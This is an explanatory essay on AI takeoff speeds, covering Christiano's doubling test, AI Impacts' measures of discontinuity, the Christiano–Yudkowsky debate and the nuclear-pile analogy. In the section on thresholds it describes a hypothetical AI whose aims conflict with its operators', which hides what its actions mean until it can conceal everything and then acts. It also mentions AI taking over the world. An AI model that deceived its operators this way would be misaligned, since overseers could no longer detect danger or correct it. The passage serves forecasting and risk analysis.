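# Gradual or sudden AI takeoff, and how it depends on what competing developers optimise

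## What gradual and sudden takeoff mean, and how a jump is measured

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. Most people who argue about takeoff expect machines to eventually match humans at nearly all intellectual work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and later far surpass them (superintelligence). They disagree about how the transition from today's systems will unfold.

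In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, debated the speed of AI takeoff in front of thousands of blog readers. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or longer and no single moment stands out. Yudkowsky thought AI would go from roughly humanlike to superintelligent in anywhere from a few hours to a few years. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), later defended the gradual view. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts the long argument Christiano and Yudkowsky had in late 2021.

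If weaker AI systems disrupt the world first, governments and companies can test them, make mistakes and respond before the most dangerous systems exist. Without that earlier disruption, safeguards have to work the first time, and whoever builds the first powerful system may hold an enormous advantage.

A takeoff is gradual, or continuous, if each large effect comes after a somewhat smaller one. It is sudden if it contains a jump, or discontinuity, which is an advance far above the earlier trend.

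### Speed and continuity

Writers on takeoff often use "slow" and "fast" to describe either how long takeoff lasts or whether it contains jumps. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined these terms by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), Bostrom measured the time from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. These categories don't specify whether progress along the way is smooth.

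Progress can be both smooth and extremely fast. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson (2023) estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to being able to do all of them. Assuming no discontinuity, he gave about a 15% chance that this takes less than a year and about a 60% chance that it takes less than five. He reasoned that the last stretch may not be much harder than what comes before it, and that AI would by then be speeding up AI research.

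Image generation has already gone through something similar on a small scale. In 2014, researchers used generative adversarial networks, an early technique for producing images, to make poor black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018 the faces were nearly photorealistic. Barnett points out in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) that no project leapt ahead in those four years. Researchers made minor improvements from one paper to the next and used more computing power.

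A slow takeoff can also include a jump. A laboratory could stumble on a method decades ahead of the trend, and the world could still take twenty years to build the chips and rewrite the rules needed for the method to have much effect.

A smooth takeoff may be faster than a sharp one, so "slow" is a poor name for it. The LessWrong writer Raemon argues in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that a smooth takeoff will probably take less calendar time on average, because AI helps to build better AI throughout. In a sharp takeoff, developers get little of that help until near the end. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, avoids the confusion by defining speed and continuity separately.

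They also create different problems for AI safety. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a fast takeoff leaves society little time to respond, whereas a jump can take capabilities beyond what existing safeguards can handle. Continuity therefore has some value even in a fast takeoff, because developers can use one generation of systems to help make the next one safe. This works much better if the next generation is only a little more capable.

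### The doubling test

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued for what he called slow takeoff and proposed a test for it that doesn't depend on agreeing when a machine counts as human-level. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Takeoff is fast if the first one-year doubling happens without a complete four-year doubling before it.

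World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. "Slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore includes a period in which the world economy grows more than six times as fast as it does today, followed by even faster growth.

Two hypothetical examples show the difference between slow and fast takeoff. Suppose growth runs at 3% for a long time, then at 20% for four years, and then output doubles in a single year. Four years at 20% multiply output by 2.07, so output doubled over four years before it doubled in one, and the takeoff was slow. Now suppose growth in the four years before the one-year doubling was 3%, 3%, 10% and 30%. Output rose by only about 52% over those years, so the takeoff was fast, even though people would have noticed a change before the doubling.

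A fast takeoff in this sense would have precedents, but they are few and very old. Daniel Kokotajlo, working with the research group AI Impacts, generalised the test to any length of time and looked for cases in which world output doubled in some number of years before it had ever doubled in four times as many. He found two in the available estimates. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. The other case is from 10,000 to 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though the records are sparse and he is less sure of it.

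The test leaves open the possibility that world output never doubles within one year, which Barnett labels "no takeoff". World output is also a contested measure, because regulation can keep capable systems out of the economy and so out of the figures. Christiano thinks slow takeoff is more likely but, according to Alexander, gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Measuring a jump in years

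The doubling test sorts whole takeoffs. To decide whether a single advance was a jump, one needs a trend to hold it against. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a technological discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would lead one to expect. The size of the jump is the number of years that the old trend would have needed to deliver the same surplus:

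size of jump in years = (actual value − value the trend predicts) ÷ (yearly rate of the trend)

Suppose a score has been rising by 2 points a year, and a new system scores 30 points higher than predicted. This is a 15-year jump, because 30 points would have taken 15 years at the earlier rate.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates the jump in a slightly different order. In its example, the last recorded value is 600 units, the trend is 2 units a year, and five years later a new development reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress on that trend. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. The formula above gives the same answer, since the trend predicted 610, the excess is 190, and half of 190 is 95. AI Impacts counts a jump of more than ten years as a discontinuity and one of more than a hundred as a large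 discontinuity. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only when a researcher judged that the new point clearly broke with an established trend.

The calculation subtracts the years that have passed, so catching up to expected progress doesn't count as a jump. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of expected progress at once, the size of the jump is zero.

The measure also depends on how fast the field is already improving, which matters a good deal for AI. If the score in the earlier example had been rising by 20 points a year, the same 30-point surplus would have been a jump of 18 months. In a fast-moving field, a very surprising result can be only a year or two ahead of trend.

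Many quantities in technology grow by a steady percentage and not by a steady amount. For an exponential trend of this kind the calculation uses logarithms, which turn equal ratios into equal steps:

size of jump in years = log(actual value ÷ predicted value) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If a quantity doubles every two years and a new result is 32 times the predicted value, the result is five doublings ahead, a ten-year jump.

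The measured size of a jump can depend on which trend it is compared with. AI Impacts normally assumes that a trend is linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. Under that assumption, the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of its time in size. But the warships used for comparison had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate itself keeps rising. Measured against a hyperbola, the ship was only about 11 to 13 years ahead, as Katja Grace reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). Economic history has the same ambiguity. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020), ten thousand years of world output fit a single hyperbolic pattern, which could fairly be called continuous, yet the Industrial Revolution was sudden on a scale of millennia.

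Measuring jumps in years of progress works well for comparing their sizes, but less well for estimating how common they are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten robust jumps of more than 100 years of progress, but the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to contain such jumps.

### Smooth in one quantity, abrupt in another

Whether a technology made a sudden jump depends on which quantity is measured. For the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, one could measure the cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning it, the number of gins in use or the number of workers injured. These may not change together, so one could jump while the others change gradually.

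Progress in aviation can look gradual or sudden depending on what is measured. The first aeroplane, in 1903, flew at up to about 30 miles an hour, and planes got steadily faster from there. But they couldn't affect the record time for crossing the Atlantic until their range grew to the 1,600 miles or so needed to cross without stopping. Passenger ships held that record and had been improving it in small steps for about eighty years. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across non-stop in around 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record jumped by more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Grace calculates that if the 1903 plane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. The 1919 jump was so large because planes had been getting faster for sixteen years before they could fly far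 enough to make the crossing.

Whether an advance in communication counts as a jump can depend even on the length of the message. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, carried 98 words in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took more than a week to cross. This was a large jump for short messages, but anything longer than about 1,400 words still travelled faster by ship.

A jump need not be a surprise, either. The speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic jumped when the first intercontinental missile flew in 1957, because a ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight and must travel extremely fast to get that far. As Grace notes, someone who had followed the smooth rise in rocket speeds could have predicted this jump, though it was not predictable from the speed of transatlantic weapons alone.

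Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's version of the point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 produces a minor paper about a benchmark, while its rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate, changes society completely. Yudkowsky worries that the effects people care about will arrive all at once, and that people will identify the quantity that was rising smoothly only in retrospect.

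Capabilities can also advance quickly while their effects lag, so Davidson distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact. He guessed that AI might take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. If those systems did what people wanted, he thought deploying them across the economy would take closer to ten years.

### What people optimise, and what they measure

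A history can be smooth in one quantity and abrupt in another. Christiano argues that quantities tend to be smooth when somebody is trying to improve them. Testing this claim requires three more terms, which a driving school can illustrate.

Suppose that the driving schools in a city compete on the share of their pupils who pass the test first time. The pass rate is their optimisation target, meaning the quantity they in fact select for, even if they advertise something else. Parents want their children to drive safely for years afterwards. Because that is hard to measure, they use the pass rate as a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for it. A pupil who can teach driving will produce more drivers, some of whom may become teachers too, so the ability to teach changes how fast the number of drivers in the city grows. No school trains for this ability and the test doesn't cover it. Pass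 rates could rise slowly for a decade while teaching ability stayed near zero, and then one school could add an instructors' course and the ability would appear within months.

In AI, the counterpart of teaching is a takeoff-relevant capability, an ability that changes the course of takeoff. The most important one is the ability to do AI research, because AI that can do research helps to produce better AI. Developers train models to reduce loss, a number that measures prediction errors. They also work to raise scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and to earn revenue. Progress on any of these optimisation targets might keep pace with research ability or diverge from it, as pass rates diverged from teaching.

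The dispute over gradual takeoff then depends on three questions. Do quantities that many people are trying to improve move smoothly? Are AI developers optimising the capabilities that drive takeoff, or at least something that rises along with them? And do the published measures track those capabilities closely enough for outsiders to tell?

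## The argument for gradual takeoff from competition and usefulness

Hanson, who argued for gradual takeoff, expected the first AIs to be human brains copied into computers. Machine learning has since progressed much faster than brain copying, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests that this probably makes Hanson's position less relevant now. Christiano's argument in "Takeoff speeds" doesn't depend on copied brains. It is based on how people develop any technology that is worth a lot of money, so it should apply to whatever kind of AI turns out to work.

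Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through the essay in a long written conversation, with Yudkowsky objecting to almost every paragraph. In words close to Christiano's own, the argument has four premises:

1. Before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.
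3. Many people are building AI and all of them want it to be useful, so its usefulness will rise steadily.
4. The rewards are so large that developers will invest heavily at every stage, and the leading ones will already have taken the easy gains.

If all of this is true, the most powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already made very strange.

### How much earlier, and how much worse

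The claim that a worse version of something comes first is close to a truism. *Homo erectus* came before modern humans, but that didn't protect other species from modern humans. The argument depends on the worse version coming early enough, and doing enough, to change the world before the better version exists.

People in this debate use "foom" for an AI improving itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind. In a second conversation, "Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky", which included the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Christiano considered how long any given AI system would take to foom if left to itself. He guessed that this time falls smoothly and roughly halves each year.

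At that rate, a system that needs a month to foom would come about five years before one that needs a day, and a system that needs two years would come about thirteen years before one that needs two hours. So nobody would see the two-hour system, because a slower one would already have foomed. These gaps are based on a guessed rate, and they would shrink if AI sped up AI research. But the conclusion holds as long as the slower system has time to finish before anyone builds the faster one.

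Cotra identified where Yudkowsky disagrees with the argument for gradual takeoff. Everyone in the conversation agreed that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would never foom however long it ran. At some point there has to be a model that would foom if it ran for long enough. Christiano expects the first such model to need a very long time and later models to need less, while Yudkowsky expects the first to need only a short time.

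Christiano thinks AI will have substantial effects while it is still weak, because designers make each system as useful as they can with what they have. He therefore rejects the picture of weak AI as a person with a handicap that shrinks each year, who achieves little until it is gone. Suppose a mind either has or lacks some general ability to learn anything, and this ability is enormously valuable. Designers would pursue it as early as possible, even if the resulting system was slow or expensive. The ability would therefore first appear in a machine too weak to do much with it.

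People also make weak systems more valuable by working alongside them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who examined Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, notes that humans can do whatever an AI can't. So a program can be worth a lot without being good at every part of a job. Wild animals don't get this kind of help, so they have to be well-rounded to survive.

Christiano's example in 2021 was software. He expected bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and so on until they sped up programming very significantly. He thought that whether a technology arrives with a jump depends mainly on whether people build the first version before or after it would be a big deal, and that they usually build it somewhat before. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, seemed to him radically better than any earlier demonstration but still not useful.

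He answers most other arguments for a sudden takeoff in the same way. AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Powerful AI may spread through the economy much faster than today's AI, but the systems in between will spread at intermediate speeds. By the time the last human leaves a process, humans will be adding only a little to its output, so removing them won't make output jump.

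I find it hard to call any of these answers wrong, taken singly.

But each of them assumes that the stage in between lasts long enough to matter, and Yudkowsky objects that it might last only days.

### What evolution was selecting for

Human evolution is the best-known counterexample to this argument. Our ancestors diverged from those of chimpanzees only a few million years ago, and chimpanzees share most of our mental abilities. If the argument applied to evolution, chimpanzees would have something like a slightly worse civilisation than ours, but they have none. This suggests that AI too might go from unimpressive to overwhelming with little in between.

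Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for civilisation. Science, toolmaking and building on what earlier chimpanzees learned help a chimpanzee leave offspring only a little, though that was enough for evolution to eventually produce humans. It therefore wouldn't be surprising if some simple change could make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. Nothing had been selecting for that change, so it could have gone unused for millions of years.

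Language shows how natural selection can fail to favour something so valuable. It takes both a speaker and a listener, so an ape born with a slight gift for it has nobody to talk to. Ngo asks what would stop speakers from lying even if others could understand them, and what would make listeners return the favour when the information was good. A group of talking apes might do very well, but natural selection acts mainly on individuals, and an individual gains very little by sharing what it knows.

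*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises Christiano's point that evolution also selects only for improvements that help in the current environment, so one ability can improve quickly for a while as another stagnates or even declines. When circumstances change, an ability that had hardly mattered may suddenly become useful. Teaching at the driving schools likewise stayed near zero until a school had a reason to offer it.

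On this reading, evolution was optimising reproductive fitness, which may have changed quite smoothly. The jump came in cultural ability, which evolution wasn't optimising. Christiano concludes that we can learn little about AI from the human case, because developers will select directly for usefulness.

Ngo calls this the changing selection pressures argument and finds it plausible but far from fully convincing. He gives very rough odds for which of three explanations is the most important reason other animals lack advanced culture. He puts 45% on Christiano's explanation, that evolution didn't directly select for cultural skills in animals with less than human abilities. He puts 40% on these skills not being very useful to such animals, and 15% on the skills being too complex for them to acquire.

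If culture is useless until a species is nearly human in other ways, selecting for it earlier would not have made the rise of humans more gradual. Ngo finds some support for this in experiments by Lewis and Laland, which suggest that the value of culture climbs steeply as copying becomes more accurate. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, a chain of learners will on average reach its first failure at the tenth attempt. At 95% it takes twenty attempts, and at 99% a hundred. A species whose memory and attention improved steadily could therefore see the value of culture rise sharply, whatever traits selection favoured.

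Ngo is also puzzled that chimpanzees evolved some altruistic behaviour but no simple form of culture, since both face the same problem of trust. He still slightly favours Christiano's explanation, because he thinks a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could plausibly give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

Christiano has another defence, which doesn't depend on what evolution was selecting for. He suspects that the mental gap between chimpanzees and humans comes mostly from brain size. Chimpanzees are extraordinarily clever by animal standards, and brains had been growing at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds. He estimates that if the relation between brain size and intelligence among humans extended down to a chimpanzee's brain size, it would predict an IQ of about 40, roughly four standard deviations below the human average. He allows that "size" may include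 improvements in the brain's design that tend to come with size. Yudkowsky doubts the comparison, partly because most people with an IQ that low have suffered some damage and don't simply have smaller brains.

### The target matters more than the optimiser's skill

One could restate Christiano's argument as the claim that evolution is a poor optimiser. Culture greatly increased human fitness, so a competent optimiser of fitness would have found it sooner. Ngo thinks this is roughly equivalent to saying that evolution had a different target. If so, the argument requires AI developers to be much better optimisers than evolution, because otherwise they will overlook things too.

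The AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah disagrees. In an exchange with Ngo, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)...*, he argues that whether takeoff is continuous depends on what is being optimised for, not on the optimiser's skill. He would expect a continuous takeoff even if humans were as bad at optimising as evolution is, so long as they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness.

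Shah gives the example of someone who wants to become a great physicist. He studies physics for years and picks up a good deal of mathematics. When he later needs abstract algebra for research in general relativity, this practice helps him learn it much faster than a typical beginner. A graph of his ability in algebra would show a sharp jump, while a graph of his ability in physics would not. The jump came because he hadn't been trying to learn algebra before, not because he had been foolish about how to learn it. Shah says the argument is likewise "that evolution wasn't trying, not that it was dumb". He would prefer to drop words like "trying" and talk only about what is and isn't selected for.

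He adds that a poor optimiser might even produce fewer jumps, because someone who only tinkers will tend to advance in small steps. Deep understanding lets people find fundamental insights, and the physics behind nuclear weapons led to one of the biggest jumps on record.

Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for many generations, always choosing the ones that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expects that progress would be much more continuous than it was in human history, at least if the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leans slightly towards thinking it would be about as abrupt as it was then. Shah thinks there is a smooth path to civilisation that evolution didn't take because it wasn't selecting for civilisation, while Ngo suspects there may not be one.

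Christiano admits that AI training can behave like evolution. Developers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes a long series of small adjustments, each meant to reduce the model's errors on the current examples. A model learning to solve arithmetic problems written in English, for example, must first understand the sentences. Until it does, better arithmetic hardly reduces its errors, so training does little to improve its arithmetic. Once it does, better arithmetic reduces its errors much more. Christiano describes this as training going from "not caring about X" to "caring about X", and the skill may then improve very quickly.

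He denies that this happens to the machine learning community as a whole. A plausible reason is that researchers, unlike SGD, can look ahead. Someone will notice that arithmetic will matter and train a model on it before any model can read the questions. Different teams also work on different skills at the same time, so a sudden gain in one team's model may not move the frontier much. Ngo accepts that this has probably been true so far, but he is less sure it will stay true for more general systems.

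### Why competition uses up the easy gains

A shared target doesn't guarantee smooth progress, because thousands of people could want the same thing and still depend on one brilliant idea. Christiano's further reason for expecting small gains is that a lot of effort has already gone into a technology by the time it matters.

At one point in Christiano and colleagues, the disagreement comes down to "innovation" versus "industry". An innovation comes from a few people trying something new. It can be far better than what came before, but it usually starts out too crude to be important. The Wright brothers' plane had to get much better before it mattered to anyone's business, and by then aviation had become an industry, with many people making many improvements. Christiano thinks the big jumps happen while a technology is unimportant because few people are working on it then.

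Diminishing returns explain part of this. As an illustration, suppose that the capability of a technology depends on all the effort that people have ever put into it:

capability = log2(1 + total effort)

Under this formula, capability rises by about one point each time total effort doubles. Suppose a newcomer adds 100 units of effort to fields of different sizes.

| Effort already spent | Capability before | Capability after 100 more units | Gain |
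|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 6.67 | 5.67 |
| 10 | 3.46 | 6.79 | 3.33 |
| 100 | 6.66 | 7.65 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 10.10 | 0.14 |

In a field with 1 unit of effort behind it, the newcomer's 100 units add 5.67 points and surprise everyone. In a field with 1,000 units behind it, the same effort adds 0.14 points, and adding 5.67 would take about 50,000 units, or 500 times as much. Christiano gives a similar explanation for AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. He says that a large laboratory had moved into a field of individual programmers.

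The formula is only an assumption with diminishing returns built in, and a field with a hidden threshold would follow a different curve. But it illustrates why Christiano cares so much about how many people have already been working on something.

Progress is also more predictable when it comes from many small improvements. Suppose that progress in one field comes from ten projects, each with an even chance of adding 10 points, and progress in another comes from a thousand projects, each with an even chance of adding a tenth of a point. Both fields gain 50 points on average, but the standard deviation is about 16 points in the first and 1.6 in the second. Christiano thought in 2021 that deep learning was already moving towards the second kind of progress, with each change to model design contributing less than the last. The averaging works only if the projects succeed or fail independently,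 so having a thousand projects doesn't make progress more predictable if they all depend on the same discovery.

A particular team could still succeed suddenly. An AI system may hardly work until its builders learn a trick such as batch normalisation, which makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano expects that to happen "all the time for individual AI projects", but not at the frontier, because the leading projects already know the tricks. A newcomer improving faster than everyone else could also quickly overtake the leader, but he bets that it would first release something slightly worse than the leader's product.

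Christiano also expects small steps because investors would have reason to fund less capable AI first. Suppose a company can raise some sum, X, to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half of X and train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over. That person would have made enormous profits for six months. The same applies to military power, since a government could have spent less, earlier, on a smaller advantage that still looked decisive.

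As a made-up example, if the final system costs $40 billion, someone should have built a $20 billion system six months earlier, a $10 billion system six months before that, and so on back to a $2.5 billion system two years before the final one. Each of these earlier systems would have made money and alerted everyone to what was coming.

The argument holds only if spending half as much achieves a large part of the effect, investors realise what they would be getting, and the law lets them sell it. Yudkowsky thinks regulation would keep many useful systems off the market, so he expects much less money to be made along the way. Christiano thinks there is plenty of room to make money in factories, chips, solar panels and data centres, and that it would be strange for every country to forbid all of it.

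### What would break the argument

Christiano would expect something closer to Yudkowsky's picture under several conditions, including a sudden leap in spending. If the world had spent $100 billion on AI research in all of history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year, his argument's assumption that effort accumulates steadily would no longer hold.

The formula above shows why. Let one unit of effort be $1 billion. If developers start with 100 units and add 1,000 more in one year, capability rises by 3.45 points. If they spread the same trillion dollars evenly over ten years, it rises by 0.99 points in the first year and 0.14 in the last. The total gain is the same, but the slower spending gives other people time to see what is happening.

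Such a surge seems most likely near the end, when everyone can see what AI is about to become. Christiano considers whether research on self-improving AI could, like research on Go, grow rapidly, from a few individuals to Google spending $10 billion within a few years. He also thinks fast takeoff is significantly more likely if the whole project is cheap. In 2021 he estimated the total cost at around $10 trillion, including chips and data centres. If it cost a small fraction of that, one organisation might get most of the way before its rivals had spent much.

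There could also be a jump if developers refused to use AI for AI research and then abruptly started. Christiano says that AI should normally take over from human researchers when it works about as fast as they do, so the handover need not change the pace much. Suppose that human researchers double the capability of AI every year, and that AI working alone would at first need four years to do the same, then two, then one. Developers who used AI as soon as it helped would hand over when AI also needed one year.

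But suppose developers refused to use AI to improve AI, perhaps because of a law, until AI alone could double its capability in three months. Progress would become four times as fast on the day they started using it. Christiano thinks a hard takeoff is very likely in this case. The sudden jump requires developers to hold back AI that could already help, since using AI that isn't good enough to help wouldn't speed up progress.

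Yudkowsky disputes the assumption that developers will know which approach will lead to general intelligence. A trillion dollars could be going into AI while almost nothing went into that approach. Somebody could then spend $1 billion on it before anyone else had spent $100 million. In the table, the field as a whole would be in the bottom row while that approach was near the top. Christiano doubts that such an approach could stay neglected for long, because a technique that helped with general problem solving would surely help with most of what people already do with machine learning.

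He has also said that he would be more inclined to think he was living in Yudkowsky's world if he saw large mismatches between what AI seems technically able to do and what it actually does, or AI that looks very smart but adds little value. Other signs would be slow growth of the AI industry, a big break in the relation between model size and performance, or a new design that improved a model as much as making it ten times larger. He expects an occasional innovation of that size in an important task, so for him much depends on how often they occur.

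The weakest part of Christiano's argument may be his response to the chimpanzee example. He writes that features of human technology that nobody is optimising "change rapidly all the time". If so, AI could improve suddenly at any ability that developers neglect, just as our ancestors did at culture. Christiano expects developers not to neglect AI research, because AI that can do it is worth so much. But customers pay for what a system does for them now, and a company can make its products a little more useful every month without getting steadily closer to a system that can do research.

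## The argument for sudden takeoff from thresholds in general intelligence

Yudkowsky agrees with Christiano that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one, but he thinks we can infer very little from this about what the slightly worse AI will do. In 1942, physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. An hour earlier, their pile of uranium and graphite could almost sustain one, but it was producing a far weaker reaction. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 plane, but Yudkowsky notes that these weren't planes that flew 80% slower.

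He argued for sudden takeoff at length in the 2021 conversations with Christiano, saying that intelligence can behave in the same way. Once a system's thinking is general enough, a small further improvement has enormous effects, and systems just below that point achieve nothing comparable.

### From technology to ability to impact

Suppose a powerful AI depends on twenty insights and an earlier system has nineteen of them. Yudkowsky denies that the earlier system must have 95% of the later one's intelligence, or even 10% of its effect on the world. He has trouble thinking of a clear case in which a predecessor with nearly all of the ideas had even a tenth of the effect. He knows of no earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. No cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

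Both examples come from markets where most of the reward goes to whoever is slightly ahead, so a near-copy can be worth little even if it works almost as well. Christiano also told Yudkowsky that he has no strong view on whether an earlier system will contain 90% of the technology, but he claims that some earlier system will be able to do practically the same things.

Yudkowsky argues more generally that technology affects the world in two steps. A design gives a system abilities, and those abilities let it do things that matter. Either step can contain a threshold. AlphaGo, for example, added only a little to the methods and hardware that AI researchers already had, yet by his account it broke the trend in how well programs played Go.

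An AI's impact can jump even when its ability rises smoothly. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose aims conflict with those of its operators and which can hide 95% of what its actions mean. The other 5% would give it away, so its best course is to do nothing. A slightly better AI that can hide everything can act, and operators who saw no trouble from the weaker one may not survive. Developers might hold back for a similar reason. If their AI could design dangerous machines but not decisive ones, they might keep it quiet until it improved, to avoid unwelcome attention.

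Yudkowsky offers these stories as counterexamples and warns against treating any of them as his forecast. They show that a technology can improve gradually without its effects growing gradually. Christiano can accept this and still think gradual change is likely, because his argument is about what usually happens to technologies that many people are working hard to improve.

### The nuclear pile

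Christiano wrote that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that simple feedback loops give little warning between the two stages, and used the nuclear pile to explain why. He had used the pile in an earlier essay, *Cascades Cycles Insight*, as an example of a cycle, a process whose output becomes its input. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms, which release more neutrons.

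The neutron multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. After n generations:

neutrons = starting neutrons × kⁿ

| Generations | k = 0.999 | k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 times the start | 1.11 times |
| 1,000 | 0.37 times | 2.72 times |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 times | 22,000 times |

The two factors differ by only 0.2%, and the piles would be hard to tell apart for the first hundred generations. After 10,000 generations, one reaction has almost died out and the other is nearly 500 million times as strong.

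In the analogy, k is the amount of further improvement that each improvement to an AI makes possible. Self-improvement peters out if k is below 1 and builds on itself if k is above 1. Yudkowsky expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come perhaps a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it.

AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* explains that Yudkowsky's analogy is about a single nuclear pile. Little happens as people add material, until the pile reaches a critical mass and the reaction runs much faster than the people who assembled the pile. People sometimes confuse this with another nuclear analogy, the sudden rise in explosive power when the atomic bomb arrived.

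The Chicago pile didn't run away, because its multiplication factor was barely above 1. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put it at 1.0006 in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At that factor, a reaction takes about 1,150 generations to double, compared with 35 at a factor of 1.02. They point out that Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, also avoided many complications by running the pile at low power. If some unknown effect had pushed the factor from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could react, Chicago would now have an exclusion zone.

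So crossing the threshold doesn't by itself make a process fast. If AI improved itself with a factor of 1.0006 and each round of improvement took a minute, its ability would double in about 19 hours. If each round took a day, doubling would take more than three years. We can't infer from the nuclear pile how long a round of AI research will take, or how quickly the factor will rise once it passes 1. Neutrons don't add uranium to a pile, but a more capable AI might raise its own factor, and progress beyond the threshold would then be faster than the table suggests.

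The analogy also leaves out human researchers, who will keep improving AI whether or not it can improve itself. They are like a steady outside source of neutrons. A pile with such a source doesn't go quiet when k is below 1. It settles at a level of

neutrons per generation = outside neutrons ÷ (1 − k)

This is twice the outside supply when k is 0.5, ten times when k is 0.9 and a hundred times when k is 0.99. On this version of the analogy, AI would greatly multiply what human researchers achieve before it could do without them. Christiano expects something close to this. He told Yudkowsky that AI might double the speed of the whole field, then double it again six months later, and again three months after that. But there could be little warning if k went from 0.9 to 1 in a few weeks.

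### Why the economy might give no warning

If Christiano is right, world output should show that something strange is happening well before the most powerful AI exists. In 2021, Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone died within seconds.

He thinks regulation and habit will keep most of the value of weaker AI out of the economy. During the Covid-19 pandemic, he argued that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that nearly all the remaining time went on getting permission to use it. An AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. Flawless machine translation wouldn't remove the laws that stop people from working abroad, and robots that could build cheap houses would face the same planning rules as human builders. He imagines a company whose AI could drive a car perfectly, but the same technology ends the world a few years before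 regulators would have approved the car.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the later conversations, went through the American economy by industry and found plenty of room for AI under existing law. Manufacturing was worth trillions of dollars, and companies were already allowed to build robotic factories. The software industry was worth nearly half a trillion, with almost no regulation of how companies wrote their code. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could pass on the machine's advice. Although Shulman expected broadly human-level AI to lead to an intelligence explosion within a year, he thought AI would produce a lot of economic value beforehand.

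Shulman's reply seems strong for software, where Yudkowsky would have looked first for a jump in income. It is weaker for industries that need permits, and Yudkowsky could reasonably say that Shulman listed opportunities without allowing for how often people fail to take them.

This part of the disagreement is hard to test because Yudkowsky's view is consistent with flat growth but, he said, doesn't rule out 10% growth from AI that is still far from general. He named some developments that would favour Christiano's view, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, or ordinary good programmers earning $20 million a year. As evidence for his own view, he suggested a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, long before AI had much effect on growth. Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance that such a proof would come before the world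 economy was growing at a sustained 7% a year, and said he wouldn't find it very surprising.

### A small change that opened many domains

Yudkowsky's main evidence that intelligence has a threshold is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors' brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting each other. People with much the same brains later built nuclear power stations, which requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no ancestor had needed. Evolution had far too little time to adapt them to each subject separately.

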